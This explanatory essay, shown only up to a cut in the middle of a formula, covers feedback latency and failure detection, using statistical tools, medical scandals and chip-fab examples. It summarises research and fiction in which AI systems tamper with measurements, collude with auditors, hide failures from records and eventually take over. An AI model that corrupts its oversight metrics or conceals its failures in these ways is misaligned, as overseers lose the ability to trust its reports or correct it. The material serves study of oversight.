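# Feedback latency: how soon reality exposes failure in the domains where AI could be deployed

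## What feedback latency is and why it bears on AI oversight

Feedback latency is the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was a good one. It varies widely between fields. Suppose an engineer in a chip factory makes a bad change to one step of the process. Test equipment runs signals through the finished chips, too many of them fail, and the engineer reverses the change. Now suppose the trustees of a pension fund set contributions too low. The fund still takes in money, publishes its accounts and pays current retirees, and a worker who joined that year may find out only thirty years later that the fund cannot pay what it promised. By then the trustees have probably left, and every contribution in the meantime has been too small.

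The length of that wait matters for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). People who hand decisions to an AI system must judge whether it is doing well, usually from early figures. A system that makes those figures look good, by whatever means, passes inspection until a later result contradicts them.

### Indicators, outcomes and records

Feedback latency is the time from a decision to the moment when somebody could observe its outcome, the result that people care about. For a pension fund, the outcome is whether retired members receive what the fund promised them, and the latency is about thirty years. An indicator is a measurement that is available earlier and stands in for the outcome when people judge how things are going. One indicator for a pension fund is its funded ratio, which is its assets divided by the estimated present cost of the pensions it owes. Publishing the funded ratio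 every month instead of every year does not shorten the latency.

A late outcome may also be ambiguous, meaning that people can easily attribute a failure to something other than the decision being tested. If a pension fund falls short, its managers can blame weak markets, members who lived longer than the actuaries expected, or an employer that stopped contributing, and they may be partly right. The failure of a batch of chips right after a single process change is much less ambiguous.

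It also matters who records the outcomes. A record is independent if the system being judged neither produces it nor can alter it. A pensioner's bank statement is an independent record of a pension fund's payments, unlike the fund's own annual report, because the fund cannot make a payment appear on the statement without paying.

The last term, metric corruption, means that an indicator improves or stays good while the outcome it stands for does not, because something acts on the indicator. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives an example from a software company. An executive who worries about errors pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers stop making the software report the problems it detects, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble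 as before. Over time the customers probably do worse, because nobody fixes the unreported problems.

Economists and social scientists described this long before anyone worried about it in AI. It is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably described it first, and distinguishes several processes that the slogan combines. In one, an imperfect indicator becomes less reliable at the extremes, even though nobody cheats. Height and basketball skill go together, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Metric corruption is more like his second case, in which a teacher notices that students who ask questions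 learn more, starts awarding marks for the number of questions, and gets questions that disrupt the lesson.

Manheim also points out that delay alone can leave a metric with very little meaning, because when an outcome falls outside any period people can measure, they may not know how the intermediate results relate to it. Latency therefore makes Goodhart's law worse. When the outcome arrives soon, people discover that an indicator no longer tracks it and replace the indicator, but when it takes thirty years, they can go on rewarding the indicator for most of that time.

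An AI system could also corrupt the measurements used to judge it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving them.

### Goals that trial and error can reach

The case for worrying about latency in AI comes largely from Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by comparing persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether voting for her would bring about the kind of society he wants. A campaign can persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error can't help him decide, because no early result will settle the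 question, so the helper has to understand why one choice would turn out better than another. Christiano similarly distinguishes reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper from increasing their real control over resources.

Institutions already favour whatever they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will strengthen this bias, because it can search huge numbers of strategies for the ones that score best. He expects that under this pressure the proxies will stop tracking what they stand for. Law enforcement, for instance, would reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people would notice and repair the proxies. Later the repairs would become too complicated for human reasoning and would need their own trial and error, again aimed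 at something measurable. People really would be getting richer for a time, and the harm would look much like problems they already complain about, such as corporate lobbying. He therefore doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and the evidence of failure would be ambiguous as well as late.

This is argument and forecast, and several readers disputed it. Tobias Baumann, commenting under Christiano's 2019 post, pointed out that human organisations have always chased what is easy to measure. He asked why AI should make that worse, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano granted that nothing in the nature of AI rules this out, but replied that machine learning, to a large extent, means trying many things and doing more of what works. His argument is therefore weaker if people find a way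 to train AI on something other than a score. Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman expected AI itself to help solve the problem. Shah thought that better systems would also improve human reasoning. Shulman thought that anyone with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the earlier damage, making a long, slow decline unlikely.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, objected to Christiano's worry on the grounds that there was little evidence for it so far, there was little historical precedent, and it was unclear why this one deserved attention among all the ways AI might speed up some things more than others. The precedent it discusses involves the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving large optimisation problems, in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan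 his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he went back to an ordinary diet. Powerful optimisation of a bad proxy did no harm here, but the absurdity was visible in the plan before anyone had eaten anything, so the feedback latency was close to zero. Christiano's worry concerns plans whose faults cannot be seen by reading them.

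### A story in which the reports stay good

In 2021, Christiano extended the argument in a short story. Its steps are conjecture about how people and machines would behave, and he presented them that way.

At first, machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and automated finance systems invest based on forecasts and audits from other automated systems. People can still follow what is happening. Later, nobody can explain why one robot design is better than another or understand the arguments about where the economy will be in six months. People judge by results instead, and they see that the company pays its shareholders, the cities survive the war games, and the investor's account balance goes up.

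Some of these results turn out to be false. An automated adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out on trying to withdraw it. A factory and the auditors who value its output collude to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine. People respond sensibly: they heavily penalize the responsible system in training when a fraud comes to light, replace audit figures with corrected ones, and use satellites to check what the city's own communications report. The systems learn to treat early indicators as a clue to the real goal, which now includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious next year.

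Training can penalize only the frauds that somebody eventually discovers, so it rewards a system equally for being honest and for never being caught. Those amount to much the same thing when outcomes arrive within a year, in a record the system cannot alter, but not when a failure would take thirty years to surface.

People keep strengthening the measurements. They audit the auditors, monitor the auditors' offices and email for threats, and back up each camera with a hundred others. This works for a long time. When drones begin to steal and kidnap, regulators introduce surveillance and bookkeeping that humans do not really understand, and everyone can tell it works because people are safe. Meanwhile, the factories mostly make parts for other factories. Stopping is still possible, but a country that stopped alone would have to accept military irrelevance.

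For a time, watchdogs could explain why some oddity was part of a real danger, and people acted on their warnings. Eventually the warnings lose their value because nobody can tell the real ones from the bogus ones. People who investigate an alleged problem can use automated auditors that report nothing wrong, or more sceptical ones that always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. By now machines have built and deployed the sensors and the networks that carry and store the data. When the collapse comes, machines plant vulnerabilities in the sensors, seize data centres and fill the training data with images in which everything is going perfectly. Humans end up dead or powerless, but none of this appears in any report and the indicators remain excellent.

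Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He made alignment somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the ending worse, and he guessed that the story sat at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those axes. Those percentiles are not a probability for the story as a whole. He also assumed that the systems generalise as their trainers hope, so that they keep trying to make things look good to well-informed human judges and do not pick up some other goal. And he assumed that AI would be capable enough over long horizons that nobody could compete without it. He guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to a wholly transformed one would take 3 to 30 years, and he set the story near the fast end. He told a commenter that the story was worse than he expected mainly because he expected people to have much longer, relative to the pace of events,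 to solve the problem.

Another commenter asked why some inspector AI could not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that it could, if it could make its case comprehensible. The story therefore works only if the plot's steps do not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, perhaps because an experiment to check them would be too expensive. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. The disagreement depends on how much humans will still understand, and in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the most likely risk scenarios as ones in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

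Christiano had also given one of the better replies himself, two years before the story. When Shulman reminded him of his earlier account of an AI that secretly reprograms a camera, he answered that he expected people, more likely than not, to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he thought they would probably avoid such crude failures for a long time. He wrote that most plausible routes to corrupted sensors pass through intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought this protection would eventually fail, but quite late.

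"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" uses a similar idea. If two cameras watch a vault and an AI hacks only one of them, the footage will not match. The paper describes small experiments that try to exploit such mismatches. In one, snippets of computer code either leave a "diamond" in a list or remove it, and some of the snippets that remove it also rewrite the checks so that every check still reports a diamond. The task is to use the internals of a language model that has learned to predict the checks to tell whether the diamond is really there. No technique came close to reliable detection, although some beat the simplest methods. The experiments used fixed datasets with discrepancies put in by hand, and no AI in them had learned to tamper, so the results are weak evidence of how easily people would catch one that had.

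The same researchers also make a more general case for optimism, arguing that for many tasks it is enough to know all the concrete, short-term outcomes that are easy to measure. If an AI runs a power plant, the most worrying failures are things like not generating electricity and instead reselling purchased power or hacking the meters. Redundant measurements would expose these failures, provided the AI does not tamper with the measurements. The researchers concede that overseers will probably have to judge an action soon after it happens, in most cases perhaps within a week, so the method can account only for short-term consequences. One reader objected that a power-plant AI might do its damage outside the plant, where nobody was measuring. The reply was that a gradual escape of that kind should first leave measurable effects nearby, and that an escape in a few actions belongs to a separate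 class of failure, which after-the-fact checks cannot handle anyway.

The power plant is a favourable example because the grid operator and the customers will know whether electricity reaches the grid. The researchers admit that some work is hard to break into short-term results. They give AI alignment research as an example, since people might recognise good work there only once a full solution exists.

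### A test that would have to run for decades

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth argues in his essay that if this loop works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. His argument leaves open how likely those cases are. The software executive's bonus scheme is one of them, because it keeps people from seeing what goes wrong. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its output, has the same flaw, since it favours the faults that raters overlook.

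He anticipates the objection that real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that important problems often become public only after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for any disaster to wipe out the species.

In Wentworth's example of leaded petrol, nobody has to hide the harm for it to go unnoticed. Lead solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. The harm, which Wentworth describes as making people more stupid and more aggressive, was not obvious and took a long time to appear. No laboratory trial of the fuel would have shown it. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale, and the public use of leaded petrol was, in effect, that test. Wentworth offers the case as an analogy and gives no measurements, but it shows that long latency can conceal a failure even when no metric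 is corrupted. Smooth running was an accurate measure of how engines ran, but it had no bearing on the outcome that mattered. Ambiguity would have made the harm even harder to detect, since a slightly lower test score or one more assault has many possible causes.

One reader of the essay replied that it is misleading to think of iterative design as either working or failing. Fields vary in how fast and how good their feedback is and in how many repeated trials they allow, and people can often recast a slow problem as a faster one. The reader gave the example of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer, which researchers have turned into a puzzle where they propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. The response agreed with most of this and gave it as the reason interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is so valuable. But the faster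 problem is only an indicator, and somebody has to know that it tracks the slow problem it replaced.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) is a longer answer to Wentworth. It supposes that developers already have a fairly powerful AI, roughly under control, that mostly accepts correction, and asks whether they could improve it step by step until it accepted correction fully. The post gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The post describes these numbers as thinking out loud and claims only that failure is not certain. It adds that plenty of fields make progress despite similarly stubborn problems.

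The discussion under the post was mainly about whether indicators are evidence at all when the thing they stand for is hard to see. The writer compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who passes harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room might still be faking, but each pass is some evidence that they aren't. A commenter replied that in practice, people who measure an easy thing to learn about a hard one are usually so wrong about how the two are related that the evidence is as likely to move them in the wrong direction as the right one. The commenter also denied that most fields with problems like these make progress anyway. Some do, the commenter said, for example because of market feedback, which works when a fair share of customers can recognise a fault. The commenter thought the others mostly stand still or end up "faking it".

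## How to calculate the time before a failure is noticed

One bad outcome rarely settles whether a decision was a mistake. If 1% of a factory's items normally fail, some will go on failing when nothing is wrong, so anyone who suspects that the factory has got worse needs enough results to tell a real change from bad luck. Detection time, the time from a decision until somebody can tell that it failed, therefore has two parts:

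*T* = *L* + *n*/*r*

Here *L* is the feedback latency, *n* is the number of outcomes people need to tell failure from chance, and *r* is the rate at which comparable outcomes arrive. Outcomes are comparable if they come from the same kind of decision made in similar conditions.

Either part can be longer. *Gradient-free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (2020) opens with the example of a website that observes a click on an advertisement within seconds, but the sale may take hours or days, or never happen. A busy website soon has plenty of sales to count, so most of its detection time is *L*. A surgeon usually knows within a month whether a patient has survived, but one who operates fifty times a year may need many years to reach *n*.

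### How many outcomes are enough

The theory behind *n* is called quickest change detection and grew out of factory quality control. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, proved one of its main results. He and Keith Devlin described the task for general readers as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations" (quoted in *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's 2024 overview of Lorden's work).

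The Shewhart chart, an early tool, compares each new measurement with a limit and then ignores it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this wastes information, which matters most when the change is small. The statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM.

Suppose an item's normal failure rate is 1% and may have doubled to 2%. The inspector scores each outcome by taking the natural logarithm of its probability at 2% divided by its probability at 1%. A failure is twice as probable at 2%, so it scores ln 2, or about +0.69. A success is slightly less probable, 98% against 99%, and scores about −0.01. The inspector adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. While the rate stays at 1%, the many small deductions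 outweigh the occasional failure, and the total keeps dropping back to zero. At 2% it climbs on average. Without the reset, a long good record would push the total far below zero, and if the system then started failing, the alarm would take longer to go off.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the inspector will put up with. Let *A* be the number of outcomes that should pass, on average, between one false alarm and the next if nothing ever changes. As *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) recounts, a threshold of ln *A* is enough to guarantee this. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, then showed that Page's rule is close to the best possible when *A* is large. No rule with so few false alarms can have a much shorter worst-case average delay than

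*n* ≈ ln(*A*)/*D*

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average score of an outcome once the rate has changed. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, reads the formula as a budget. The alarm needs ln *A* units of evidence, and each outcome supplies *D* units on average.

In the example, *D* is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015, or about 0.0039. If the inspector accepts one false alarm in 100,000 outcomes, ln *A* is about 11.5 and *n* is about 2,900. Those 2,900 outcomes would contain roughly 59 failures, compared with the normal 29.

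Being stricter about false alarms adds little to *n*, because *n* grows only with the logarithm of *A*. A plant that tests 100,000 items a day would have a false alarm every day if *A* were 100,000. If it wanted one every ten years, *n* would rise only to about 5,000. The size of the change matters far more, because after a small change the outcomes look almost the same as before and each one carries very little information. The times below cover only the counting, without *L*, and assume that the school system's results arrive evenly through the year.

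| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Outcomes needed (*n*) | Plant, 100,000 items a day | School system, 3,000 leavers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 80 | about a minute | 10 days |
| 2% | about 2,900 | 42 minutes | 1 year |
| 1.5% | about 10,500 | 2.5 hours | 3.5 years |
| 1.1% | about 235,000 | 2.4 days | 78 years |

The latency, *L*, adds to this time. If an item takes three months to pass through the plant and is tested only at the end, a change to the first step that doubles the failure rate will be noticed after three months and 42 minutes. If the failure in the school system is long-term unemployment twenty years after leaving, a change in teaching that doubles its rate will be noticed after about 21 years. Better counting would barely shorten either delay. Reducing *L* would, which is why people look for a surrogate, an early measure that has correlated with the late outcome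 in past data.

Failure takes longer to notice in a national reform than in either of these cases. A country that reorganises its schools once has made one decision, so *r* is close to zero. A government that passed a comparable reform every year would need about 2,900 years to reach *n*, even if each reform showed its result immediately.

Xie and colleagues give an example in which CUSUM takes 60 observations to detect a shift far too small to see by eye. That delay is two months if one observation arrives each day, and one second if 60 arrive each second. A lower threshold would have detected the shift sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th observation, before the real change at the 500th.

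The formula gives the delay for the best possible detector, and real ones can be much slower. Itkin applied it to language models that start making things up partway through an answer, measuring delay as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that reach the reader before a monitor reacts. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum of about 1.3 tokens. A trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, but it missed more than two thirds of all cases. Counting the misses, its delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traced much of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the signals the detector received.

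### When the alarm could have sounded at Bristol and for Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) reanalyzed the deaths in two British medical scandals to find out when a test of this kind could have raised an alarm. It used a test closely related to CUSUM, which Abraham Wald had introduced in the 1940s under the name in the paper's title. Wald's test adds up the same scores as CUSUM but has two thresholds, one for concluding that the rate has risen and another for concluding that it has not.

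A fair test must account for how ill each patient is. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of CUSUM that does this by basing each score on the patient's expected chance of dying. In a test for doubled odds of death, a patient's death adds 0.68 to the total if their risk was 1%, and 0.29 if it was 50%.

The first scandal concerned heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the test to deaths of children under one from 1984 to 1995, and found that it could have raised an alarm once the 1991 edition of the national register of heart operations came out. People had raised concerns earlier. According to the public Bristol Inquiry, informal concerns about the outcomes of heart surgery in general reached Catherine Hawkins, the regional health authority's manager, in 1987. She recalled that John Roylance, the head of the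 Bristol district, attributed the problem to one individual who soon retired, though he told the inquiry he would not have given that explanation. In about 1990 the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin wrote, in a letter the inquiry quotes, that the unit's mortality for open heart surgery on infants was "one of the highest in the country".

So a statistical alarm would have come after the first warnings, and might have reinforced them more than it added new information. Willis (1998) took this view in a letter to the *BMJ*, *The aftermath of the Bristol case*, under the heading "Case arose through a failure of action, not of detection". The formula covers only the time to detection, not the further time managers take to believe the result and act on it.

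Harold Shipman was a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on which data they used and whom they compared him with. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) report in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that he killed his 65th confirmed victim in January 1986, so about 150 of the confirmed murders came after the earlier date. The 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had figures on the death rates of individual family doctors.

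A research team at Imperial College London later tested whether routine monitoring could work by running CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. According to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the murders of babies at an English hospital, Shipman crossed the threshold in this analysis about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have produced around 320 alarms over those seven years, each needing an investigation. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts as a screening tool.

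The method also works outside scandals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran the same type of test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts and compared the results with the state's published assessments. Of 83 yearly hospital results, the test flagged six, at three hospitals, and the state had flagged five, at two hospitals.

### What happens while everyone waits

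Detection time matters because of exposure, the number of decisions taken and the harm done before anyone detects the failure. If every decision produces one outcome, exposure is the decision rate multiplied by the detection time:

*rT* = *rL* + *n*

In three months the plant makes about 9 million items under the bad process, and the doubled failure rate spoils an extra 90,000 of them. Only 2,900 items are needed for the count. The school system gives about 63,000 pupils the worse teaching, and about 630 more of them end up unemployed.

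If AI lets the plant make ten times as many items, counting takes four minutes instead of 42, but exposure rises from 9 million items to 90 million because the latency has not changed. If results arrived at once, exposure would stay at about 2,900 items however fast the plant ran. Raising the rate of decisions is therefore fairly safe where feedback is immediate but multiplies the damage where it is slow.

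Christiano formalises the favourable case as the low-stakes setting. Stakes are low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system can then learn from its mistakes before they add up to much harm.

His definition has the AI make *T* decisions in a row, so *T* now counts decisions instead of time. ρ is the most that any one choice can matter, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards. The latency *k* is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train the AI on the results of a given decision and deploy the new version. The goal is for the AI's total performance to fall short of a fully aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*, written O(ρ*k*√*T*). Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the allowed average loss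 per decision shrinks as *T* increases.

The bound can take a long time to become useful. Where training has to wait for real outcomes, *k* is at least the number of decisions made during the feedback latency, which is 9 million for the plant. An AI can lose at most ρ per decision, or ρ*T* in total. Ignoring the constant, the bound is below that maximum only when *T* exceeds *k*², which for the plant is 81 trillion items, or over two million years of production. For a system retrained after every hundred decisions, the threshold is 10,000 decisions.

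Christiano's argument that ordinary training could reach the goal assumes that developers can compute exactly how good each choice was. He concedes that they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He therefore asks only that the AI do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe, and he does not think this changes the basic picture. The strict proof covers only a well-behaved class of mathematical problems that excludes neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. The setting also assumes that the AI cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize control. Even so, he does not regard low stakes as safe, because things could still get worse through a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

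### Learning from late results

The theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that act repeatedly and adjust to what they observe, suggests that waiting can worsen results by less than a factor of *k*. It usually measures performance by regret, the gap between what the algorithm achieved and what the best fixed strategy would have achieved in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how outcomes arise. Delay adds an amount to the regret when outcomes follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies the regret when outcomes can change in any way, as though an opponent were choosing them.

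*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies an algorithm that acts in episodes and learns the loss from each one only after some later episode. The losses can change adversarially, and the delays can be of any length. If the algorithm eventually sees the losses for all its options, the bound on its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes plus the sum of all the delays. A constant delay of 99 episodes therefore makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no delay, whereas Christiano's bound would be about a hundred times as large. The two problems differ, but by this reckoning the plant's AI could start to do better than the worst case after roughly three months, when the first results come in. If the algorithm sees only the loss from the option it chose, the guarantee is weaker, with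 a power of two thirds in place of the square root.

These results assume that the true loss is eventually observed. One proposal is to reward an AI immediately based on a best guess, then revise the reward as more information comes in. A writer on AI risk who expected companies to do this by default argued that it would keep training fast while teaching the AI to plan further ahead. Developers could also use it to punish bad behaviour that they discover late. The objection was that it might cause the AI to care about outcomes months in the future, which one participant in the discussion thought was close to what a system would need to become a major danger. An AI with longer-term aims has more reason to influence what its overseers will later find.

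*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) expresses the same idea mathematically for several learners adapting to one another. The algorithm uses a "hint", a guess at feedback it has not yet received, and adds the difference between the hint and the real feedback when that feedback arrives. Part of its regret depends on the error in each hint multiplied by how far the algorithm's decisions have moved since the hint was used, so a bad guess does little harm if those decisions have barely changed.

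### Where the formula is too hopeful

The formula treats each outcome as independent, but school leavers in the same year enter the same job market, so a recession could look like bad teaching. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*, where *m* is the size of a group and *c* is the correlation between its members. With 3,000 leavers a year and a correlation of only 0.01, a year's leavers provide as much evidence as about 97 independent ones. Collecting enough outcomes then takes about 30 years instead of one, and detection takes 50. For the same reason, a single national reform provides limited evidence even if millions of pupils go through it.

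Xie and colleagues report that the formula has the same form when outcomes depend on one another, but *D* is replaced by the information each outcome adds given the earlier ones. The amount by which dependence slows detection varies. In Itkin's experiment, the scores were strongly correlated, yet the standard correction overestimated the slowdown about tenfold.

The example also assumed that the inspector knew both failure rates, but usually nobody knows how bad a failing system will be. Xie and colleagues describe tests that search over all the possible new rates, though these need much more computation. The normal rate may be uncertain as well. For such cases, Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, reversed the problem by fixing how quickly the test must catch a given bad rate and then making false alarms as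 rare as possible. Spiegelhalter and colleagues' two dates for Shipman, twelve years apart, suggest how much the comparison can matter. The Imperial team found that death rates varied more than thirtyfold between family doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages.

The most serious limit is that the people being judged may write the records. The experts who analysed Bristol's results for the Bristol Inquiry used national hospital statistics and the national register, but also the surgeons' own logs. Shipman signed many of his victims' death certificates and could lie about the cause, but he could not hide the deaths. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor reviewing Shipman's practice, compared the number of certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. Baker estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over. A year later, the inquiry into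 the murders confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

A system that can keep some failures out of the record slows detection disproportionately. If the true failure rate has doubled to 2% but the system hides a quarter of its failures, the record shows 1.5%, and *n* rises from about 2,900 to about 10,500. If it hides half of them, the record shows the normal 1%, so *D* is zero and no number of outcomes will set off the alarm.

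## Chip manufacturing and logistics

Chip factories and delivery companies get results quickly and in large numbers. Test equipment checks every chip on a finished wafer, and depot staff can see each evening which parcels are left. These fields should be among the easiest in which to catch a failing AI system early. Yet Intel took nearly two years after the first sales to explain why some of its processors were wearing out, and auditors keep finding false delivery records at the United States Postal Service.

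### Four chances to catch a bad wafer

A chip factory, or fab, builds hundreds of identical chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and repeat this with variations through several hundred steps. An advanced wafer typically spends about three months in the fab, a period engineers call its cycle time.

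Engineers have four main chances to notice that a step went wrong. The delays below are typical for an advanced chip and are measured from the faulty step to the check.

| Check | What engineers look at | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| In-line inspection | Film thickness, line width and stray particles on a sample of wafers | Minutes to a few days |
| Electrical test | Small test circuits in the strips between the chips | Days to three months |
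| Die test | Every chip on the finished wafer | Up to three months |
| Field use | Customers' machines | Months to years |

A die is a bare chip, before the manufacturer cuts it from the wafer and packages it. The yield is the share of a wafer's dies that pass the die test. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect kills a chip, so

*Y* = e^(−*sd*)

where *s* is the area of the chip and *d* is the average number of defects per unit of area. With chips of one square centimetre and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90%. If the density of defects doubles, the yield drops to about 82%.

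Engineers would need about 330 chips to notice a change that large, by the formula for *n* with one false alarm per 100,000 chips, and a wafer holds roughly 640 chips of that size. Real defects cluster, so engineers would want to see several wafers, but a large fab finishes several in a few minutes.

The wait for the die test does far more damage. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, and an early step goes wrong on every wafer in a way that only the die test can detect. By the time the first bad wafer reaches that test, perhaps two and a half months later, about 125,000 more have been through the same step. In-line inspection is meant to shorten this wait, but its results are only indicators, since a film can have the right thickness and the wrong chemistry.

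### Predicting measurements that nobody takes

Measuring a wafer takes time on an expensive machine, so fabs measure only some of them, often one or two in each lot of 25. Virtual metrology estimates the measurements for the rest. The machine that processes a wafer records its own temperatures, pressures, gas flows and electrical power. Engineers train a model on past wafers that were measured, so that it learns to predict the measurement from these sensor readings. The model can then predict the film thickness of every wafer almost as soon as the processing step ends.

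If a model mispredicts the measurements of every wafer, engineers usually find out within hours, because the next physical measurement disagrees. A rare error can go unnoticed much longer. If the model is wrong about 2% of wafers and the fab measures one wafer in 25 at random, the fab will process an average of 1,250 wafers before it measures one that the model got wrong. Even then, an engineer who sees one odd value may blame the measuring tool. If the fault lies in a property that the fab neither predicts nor measures, nobody will notice until the electrical test or the die test.

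Many fabs also use the predictions for one wafer to adjust the settings for the next. Suppose the target is a film 100 nanometres thick, and the model starts to predict 2 nanometres too little after a technician replaces a sensor. The controller deposits film for slightly longer until the prediction returns to 100. The real film is now 102 nanometres thick while the engineers' chart shows a process exactly on target, which is metric corruption even though nobody cheated.

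One physical measurement would expose the error, but fabs have a reason to take fewer measurements. One way to do so is to let the model pick which wafers to check, for instance those with unusual sensor readings. A wafer with normal readings and a bad film would then never be measured, so the record engineers use to judge the model would depend partly on the model. A fab can avoid this by also measuring some wafers at random.

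### TSMC's contaminated photoresist

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for many of the world's chip designers, discovered contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B on 19 January 2019, according to its annual report. The cause was a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that takes the printed pattern. In a statement on 15 February, TSMC (2019) explained that abnormal treatment of one component had created a foreign polymer in the batch. The fab had used the batch on wafers for 12- and 16-nanometre chips, and engineers noticed the effect only later, when the yield of those wafers departed from normal.

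TSMC stopped using the material at once. By mid-February it had assessed every affected wafer and decided to scrap more of them than it had first estimated. It expected to lose about US$550 million in first-quarter revenue and recover the same amount in the second quarter, when it would deliver replacements. The loss it recorded was much smaller, at NT$3.4 billion (about US$110 million), and it expected its gross margin for the year to fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Press reports put the number of wafers between 10,000 and 30,000, but the company never confirmed either figure, according to AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*.

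TSMC did not say when the fab first used the batch, but the cycle time suggests a delay of weeks, or a few months at most. Once the yield fell, the failure was hard to dispute, because it was traced to one batch from one supplier. But the batch had already passed whatever checks TSMC made on incoming materials, and in-line inspection had not caught its effect in time. TSMC responded by tightening both. Virtual metrology would probably have done no better, because temperature and pressure readings would not reveal a stray polymer in the resist.

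### Ageing a chip in six weeks

Some chips pass every factory test and then wear out early. Manufacturers can't wait ten years to find out, so they run a sample of chips at high temperature and raised voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and count the failures. The survivors' record is a surrogate for years of ordinary use. To work out how many years, engineers use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how much faster a chemical or physical process runs when it is hotter:

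*F* = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

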